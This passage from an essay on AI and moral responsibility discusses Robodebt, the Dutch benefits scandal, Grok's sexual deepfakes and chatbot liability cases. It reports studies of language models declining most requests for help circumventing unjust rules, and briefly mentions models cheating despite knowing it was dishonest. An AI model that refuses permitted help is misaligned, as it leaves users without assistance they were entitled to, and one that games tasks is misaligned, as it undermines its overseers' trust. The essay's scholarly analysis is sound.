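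The case strongly supports the rival explanation, that harm comes from operators' aims, but automation made the harm much larger. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and at its height the system sent about that many letters a week. A clerk who opened a student's file might have noticed that the student worked only in summer. Once the system handled the files, nobody had to look at them, so fewer people were in a position to object.

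In Pettit's terms, the government dominated these claimants through the software. Claimants could appeal, and a tribunal ruled against averaging in several cases, but the department neither challenged those rulings in court nor changed its method. It is harder to say whether the scheme was also oppressive in Young's sense. She counts dependence on welfare offices as part of marginalisation, and many of the claimants were poor. But she also says oppression affects social groups whose members share an identity, and people who claim benefits for a few months between jobs may have little else in common.

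### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud in claiming childcare benefits, mostly in the 2010s. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past applications and gave each new one a risk score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that they received no information about why those scores were high.

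A model trained on the results of earlier investigations can also repeat their biases. Suppose that 5% of applications from both citizens and foreigners contain a mistake, but officials have examined 10% of the citizens' applications and 40% of the foreigners'. They will have found mistakes in 5 of every thousand applications from citizens and 20 of every thousand from foreigners. A model trained on these totals will rate foreigners as four times as risky, and if officials use its scores to choose which applications to examine, the next set of data will seem to confirm the scores.

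The Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of data about nationality. The government had already resigned over the scandal. The model's bias fits Young's account much better than the Australian formula does, because it added to disadvantages immigrants already faced and treated Dutch citizenship as the norm for applicants.

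But the risk model only chose whom to investigate. Families lost their savings and homes because of how the tax authority treated them afterwards. It interpreted the law to mean that parents who couldn't account for a small part of their childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €15,000 and couldn't prove it had paid the last €200 of its own share might owe all €15,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation until 2019. An unbiased model would have spread the suffering more evenly, but the families it selected would still have faced financial ruin.

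### When software decides more fairly than people

Officials and judges make unfair decisions without software. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared immigration judges in the same Miami courthouse. One judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%, and applicants had no control over which judge they got. A fixed rule would at least have treated similar cases alike.

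Software can also predict better than judges do. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. In their simulation, following the model would have cut missed court dates by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 42% without more missed dates. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These are estimates from past cases, and real judges might ignore the model or use it selectively.

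The strongest argument for automation may be that researchers can test a program in ways they can't test a person, and so can find and correct its bias more precisely than a doctor's. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) tested a program that selected American patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also showed that predicting illness as well as cost could remove most of the bias.

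But being easy to test protects people only if someone runs the test honestly and has the power to act on it. Robodebt's formula was very easy to check, and lawyers had identified the problem before it was in use. It still ran for four years, partly because an official misled the person whose job was to check it. Sparks and Jayaram want less discretion, for reasons the Miami judges illustrate, and Robodebt shows why they are right to insist that people must be able to contest the results.

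### When a rule deserves no obedience

Unlike Robodebt's software, language models can discuss whether a rule is lawful, and people who face an unfair rule may now ask one for help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested how models respond to such requests. They had Gemini 3 Pro write 1,290 messages from invented users who wanted to get around a rule. A few of the rules were fair, for comparison. In the other cases, the authority had no right to make the rule, the rule itself was bad, somebody was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One user was a journalist under an authoritarian censor. The team removed cases where a reasonable person might have defended the rule.

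The researchers sent the messages to 18 model versions from seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified the replies. The models declined 75.4% of the requests for help getting around a bad rule. Even when the help required no dangerous knowledge, they declined 59.6% of the time.

The models distinguished somewhat between bad rules and fair ones. They helped users get around bad rules 24.6% of the time and fair ones 4.2% of the time. The versions of GPT-5.4 were the strictest and helped with bad rules only 8% to 11% of the time. Grok 4 helped with 58% of the bad rules, but also with a third of the fair ones. Pattison and colleagues conclude that Grok was more permissive without being more discerning. The gap between its two rates was 24.5 percentage points, slightly larger than the average of about 20, but that small improvement isn't worthwhile if it means helping so many people break rules that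 protect others.

In more than half of their refusals, the models considered whether the rule deserved obedience. The real share is probably lower, because human reviewers found that GPT-5.4 was too generous in recognising this. Still, the result resembles the cases where models cheated on instruction after being told that cheating was dishonest. In both, the relevant consideration was present but did not determine what the model did.

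The 75.4% figure probably overstates the moral failure. Pattison and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it offered sympathy, information or a legal alternative but didn't help the user break the rule. A tenant whose landlord discriminates against families may do better with a lawyer's address than with advice on hiding a child. The models also had only the user's word for what had happened, which could have been false. The study found that models mostly declined to help with disobedience, but it didn't find that they pressured anyone to obey.

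Chatbots' refusals to help people get around rules could increase the power of whoever makes the rules. People used to share ways around absurd rules on public forums, where others could find them later. If they ask a chatbot instead, and a few companies' models give most of the advice, those companies will partly decide which rules people learn to resist.

### The Grok images

Refusing too little can be worse than refusing too much. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could send its chatbot, Grok, a photograph of a real person and ask it to undress them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, some of which also showed them being hurt. The number is an estimate that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample of Grok's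 images.

Grok was doing what somebody else had asked, not making a decision about the people in the photographs, who were not users. Many of them were women, and the images fit Young's account of violence, which includes harassment meant to humiliate members of a group. A woman who knows that any stranger can do this to her photograph may stop posting photographs, even if nobody ever does it. This is close to Pettit's idea of domination, except that X had given the power to millions of strangers.

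Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X said publicly that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom (2026) published an update on the X investigation in October.

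The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December 2026. EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk, and that one of them described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts the ban was needed, since regulators could have enforced the rules they already had.

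The central argument seems to fit this case well. Grok's task was to satisfy the user, and it did so even though this violated the rights of the person in the photograph. A system whose moral judgments guided its conduct would have refused, even if its operator had forgotten to forbid such images. But the operator had good reason to forbid them. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users, and argues that the company left out safeguards for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

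A system also doesn't need much moral judgment to avoid this particular wrong. A flat rule against undressing real people would block nearly all of these images, and users would lose almost nothing of value. Grok's operator had this simple rule available but didn't enforce it. Lack of judgment explains more of the harm in cases like the journalist's, where no simple rule gives the right answer. A flat rule against helping people break rules, for example, would prevent a system from helping the journalist get around the censor.

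## Who is responsible when the system cannot be

When Grok undressed people in photographs, X said that users who made illegal content would face consequences, and critics blamed the company for leaving out safeguards. Punishing Grok would have made no sense. If artificial agents are not moral agents, only people can be blamed for what those agents do, and some philosophers think that in some cases no one can fairly be blamed.

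### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people usually assign responsibility for machines and other artefacts. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In both cases, the responsible party is whoever had control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.

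Machines that learn while in use don't fit this pattern. Matthias imagines an elevator that learns by trial and error how to keep waiting times short in a busy office building. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer built the system correctly, but trial and error involves errors, and the settings that stranded the executive came from the elevator's own experience in that building. The argument can be set out in four steps:

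1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could foresee and control what caused it.
2. Nobody has enough foresight or control over some of what a learning system does.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. So nobody is to blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.

Matthias accepts that blameless accidents already happen. If a technician steering a Mars rover remotely loses it in a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss. He worries that such cases will multiply as people hand more tasks to machines, and he thinks people won't be willing to give those machines up.

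Most chatbots don't adjust their weights while talking to users, but the second premise may still apply to them, because no developer can predict from a model's billions of weights what it will say to a particular person. Kneer and Christen (2024) report in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* that some philosophers now attribute the responsibility gap to this opacity, whether or not the system is still learning.

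### Foreseeing harm without foreseeing the victim

An operator may be unable to predict a particular mistake and still know that mistakes will happen. Suppose that a company's chatbot gives a seriously wrong answer in one conversation out of 10,000, and has a million conversations a month. The company should expect about 100 wrong answers a month. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of a month without any is

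$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-100},$$

which is practically zero. Matthias mentions statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote and dismisses it, because it doesn't guarantee that a machine will work properly on a given occasion. But people are often to blame for risks whose victims they couldn't have named. A driver who speeds past a school every morning doesn't know which child will step into the road.

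The law of negligence takes this approach. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that someone is negligent if they omit a precaution when

$$B < pL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. If each of the 100 wrong answers costs a customer $600, the expected loss is $60,000 a month. A company that could prevent them all by spending $10,000 a month on checks, and doesn't, is negligent by this standard.

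In many cases where no one seems responsible for what a system did, someone was negligent. For example, a companion app may learn to single out lonely users because its developer rewarded it for minutes of use and never checked how it was increasing them. Each published failure of this kind leaves developers with less excuse for repeating it.

Some harm will remain even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Matthias describes a system that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers built it to rarely miss a cancer, and accepted that it would sometimes wrongly report cancer in a healthy patient. Such a patient may suffer badly from the false alarm even though no one did wrong. This is a misfortune, like the loss of the rover, and the law can require the operator to compensate the patient without blaming anyone.

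Blaming the operator also doesn't settle why the harm happened. Under the central argument, operators are to blame for deploying systems that lack the judgment to restrain themselves, while under the rival explanation they are to blame for their own aims. A company may deserve blame for both.

### A robot that commits a war crime

This reply is hardest to defend when the harm doesn't look like an accident. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

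Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army about the system's limits, and a system designed to make its own choices may make ones they didn't intend. The commanding officer took a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery shells that may land off target. But a shell doesn't choose where to land, and Sparrow thinks the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer. The aircraft cannot be responsible because nobody can punish a thing that doesn't suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

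The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the last step. Retraining or destroying the aircraft might prevent more killings, but it seems closer to repairing a machine than to punishing a wrongdoer, and there would still be nobody accountable to the soldiers' families.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Child soldiers make real decisions that their commanders don't fully control, but they are too young to be fully responsible for those decisions. He thinks this makes it hard to say who is responsible for what they do. Yet if a commander gave a ten-year-old a rifle, most people would blame him more because he couldn't control how the child used it. An officer who sends out a weapon that might decide to kill prisoners can be blamed for the same reason.

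Sparrow could reply that this only makes the officer responsible for deploying the weapon, and that somebody should answer for the killing itself. Suppose the aircraft had spared prisoners in thousands of realistic tests, so that the officer had good reason to trust it. The families would then see the killing as deliberate, yet no person would be to blame. A responsibility gap is most plausible in a case like this. The wrongs people have suffered from companion apps, welfare formulas and image generators are different, because somebody could have expected them.

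Others try to close the gap by sharing responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that it can be divided among the people in the military chain of command. This is fair if several people each made a small mistake, but it also lets each of them blame the others, which Nissenbaum called "the problem of many hands" in 1996. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that somebody could accept responsibility in advance, in return for the prestige of an office. The families would then know whom to hold responsible, but an office-holder without the power to refuse the weapon would just be a willing scapegoat.

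### When the nearest person takes the blame

People can become scapegoats without agreeing to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, which protects the technology's reputation. The phrase comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot could not work without them. Two junior pilots, who had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, had to fly the plane themselves. One of them pulled the nose up, when a stalling plane needs its nose lowered. The plane then tilted so steeply that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped warning of a stall.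 Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

The pilots made mistakes, and American news reports focused on those mistakes. Airbus had already recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. Elish points out that American rules make the pilot "directly responsible" for an aircraft even though software controls it for most of a flight.

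In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver at the wheel looking down just before the crash. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking did not work while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

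Not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer got the blame because the technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and because investigators had traced the fault to the software before most people heard about it. Elish therefore expects crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, especially when somebody was present who seemed able to have prevented it.

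A popular safeguard is to have a person approve an automated system's decisions. But a clerk who must confirm hundreds of risk scores a day, without seeing the reasons for them, will look responsible for every mistake. A person who approves a decision is fairly to blame for it only if they had the information, time and authority to overrule the system.

### When people blame the machine

Véliz is more concerned about blame falling on the machine. She argues that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design, commission and audit them will escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Locking a robot in a cell, she says, would not punish it, because the robot does not value its freedom.

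People assign some blame to machines. Kneer and Christen turned Sparrow's case into an experiment with 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants read about General Smith, who sends an aircraft to bomb a factory. The pilot, either a man or an AI system, bombs surrendering soldiers instead. Participants rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7. The table gives the differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. A value of 0.8 or more usually counts as large.

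| Country | How much more responsible the human pilot was than the AI pilot | How much more responsible the general was when the pilot was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

The AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was still above the middle of the scale, although almost no philosopher thinks such a system can be morally responsible. Kneer and Christen asked about causal responsibility first, so that people would not confuse it with moral responsibility. They warn that manufacturers or commanders could exploit this readiness to blame machines. But in their experiment, people held the general more responsible for sending an AI than for sending a human.

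Other experiments give more support to Véliz's worry. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) measured blame by how much participants chose to punish others. According to Kneer and Christen, the results showed that people who delegated a task to a machine escaped punishment more than people who delegated it to a person. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people tend to blame an AI when doing so serves their own interests.

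*A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of when people see machines as moral agents. Few of the studies measured this directly, because psychologists have only recently developed a scale for it, so the review also relies on indirect signs such as blame. It describes the results as showing "incomplete" or "partial" moral agency. Human-like behaviour makes people more likely to see a machine as a moral agent. Their judgments also vary with their age and culture, and with whether the setting is military or otherwise high-stakes.

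How much responsibility people assign also depends on the kind of machine. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 people to rate 26 things, some of them AI systems. Tesla's self-driving car got the highest moral rating of any AI system, and people rated it about as responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. They rated ChatGPT no more capable of feeling pleasure or pain than a rock. People seem willing to hold a machine partly responsible without believing that it can feel, though Véliz and Sparrow think they shouldn't.

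This shows that a company's design choices can influence who gets blamed, but not that machines deserve blame. If a company gives its chatbot a name, a personality and a habit of apologising, customers may be angrier with the chatbot and less angry with the company.

### A chatbot that could not answer for itself

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him that the airline did not allow this. He took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and decided the case in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

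Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. Foster and Company's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* quotes tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Mondaq reports that he also thought it unreasonable to expect customers to check one part of the site against another, and that Moffatt, the customer, received C$812.02 in total.

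Rivers held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and he did not need to find that anybody there had foreseen the chatbot's answer. The negligence reply deals with Matthias's argument in the same way. The case was easy because the loss was simple to calculate and both sides agreed that the information was misleading. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

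### Products, speech and a settlement

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. According to the complaint, he had become increasingly isolated from reality during months of sexualised conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character.

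The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were speech protected by the US First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway declined to dismiss the case on that ground, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. FIRE, a free-speech group that opposed the ruling, calls her analysis cursory in its summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. AI CERTs reports that she let the negligence and product liability claims go ahead, treating the chatbot as a product.

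Whether a chatbot is a product can affect whether a family is compensated for an injury when nobody was to blame. American law can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful, but people who provide a service usually have to pay only if they were negligent.

The free speech argument could have the opposite effect. AEI, a think tank, explains that if the First Amendment protects chatbots' output, most negligence claims would probably fail unless the output met the strict legal test for inciting violence. Companies could then claim protection for a chatbot's words as speech while denying responsibility for them because no person had chosen them. Defenders of protection can reply that the First Amendment also protects people's right to receive information, whoever or whatever produces it. That argument is serious for a chatbot that answers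 questions about politics, but weaker for a character that has a sexual conversation with a child.

No jury considered these arguments. In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, and the judge dismissed hers. Fortune (2026) reports that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Conway's ruling therefore remains one judge's preliminary view. According to AEI, the case left open whether chatbots are products, whether their output is protected speech, and how to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide when many other things may have contributed. The Associated Press (2026) reports that other families have filed similar lawsuits, including some against OpenAI. Courts may answer some of these questions in those cases.

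### Whether to build artificial moral agents

If the problem is that machines can't make moral judgments, engineers could try to build some that can. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, describe a dispute about whether they should. In 2019, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons for building such machines and rejected them all. One reason was that machines will inevitably face moral situations in places such as hospitals. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins replied that a therapy dog also works among sick and frightened people, but nobody expects it to make ethical decisions about their care. They think engineers should focus on making machines safe and reliable.

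Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan answered in 2020 that this is right for many machines but not all, because a self-driving car in an emergency may have no time to consult a person. Sison and Redín object that people decide whether to put such cars on the road in the first place. They also doubt that a machine can be a moral agent if it chooses only the means to a goal somebody else has set.

Philosophers still disagree about artificial moral agents, but developers are already working toward them. Formosa and Ryan define such an agent as a machine that makes ethical judgments and acts on them in new situations without a person's input at the time. A company that trains a model's character so that it will behave well in situations its written rules don't cover is trying to build something like this. The comparison with a therapy dog is also less convincing for language models, because people ask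 them whether to report a colleague or leave a marriage, and even a refusal to answer may affect what the person does.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's advice is still good where a simple rule would work, as it would for an image generator that undresses people. One can also defend the project without thinking it has succeeded. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that current systems lack genuine agency and autonomy, partly because they work within objectives that others have set.

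Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers have spent too long on what machines are. They propose asking how far machines should take part in practices that normally assume moral agency, such as holding one another responsible. Véliz finds this unsatisfying. She thinks the practical answer depends on the philosophical one, because if machines are not moral agents, somebody else has to take responsibility for what they do.

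Moffatt's case gives each side some support, because Rivers decided it without any theory of moral agency but assumed that a chatbot could not answer for itself. Behdadi and Munthe's question is useful because responsibility involves several practices, and a machine might take part in some but not others. For example, a welfare office could let software explain to a claimant how it had calculated a debt, as long as a named official had to answer for the debt and had the power to cancel it.
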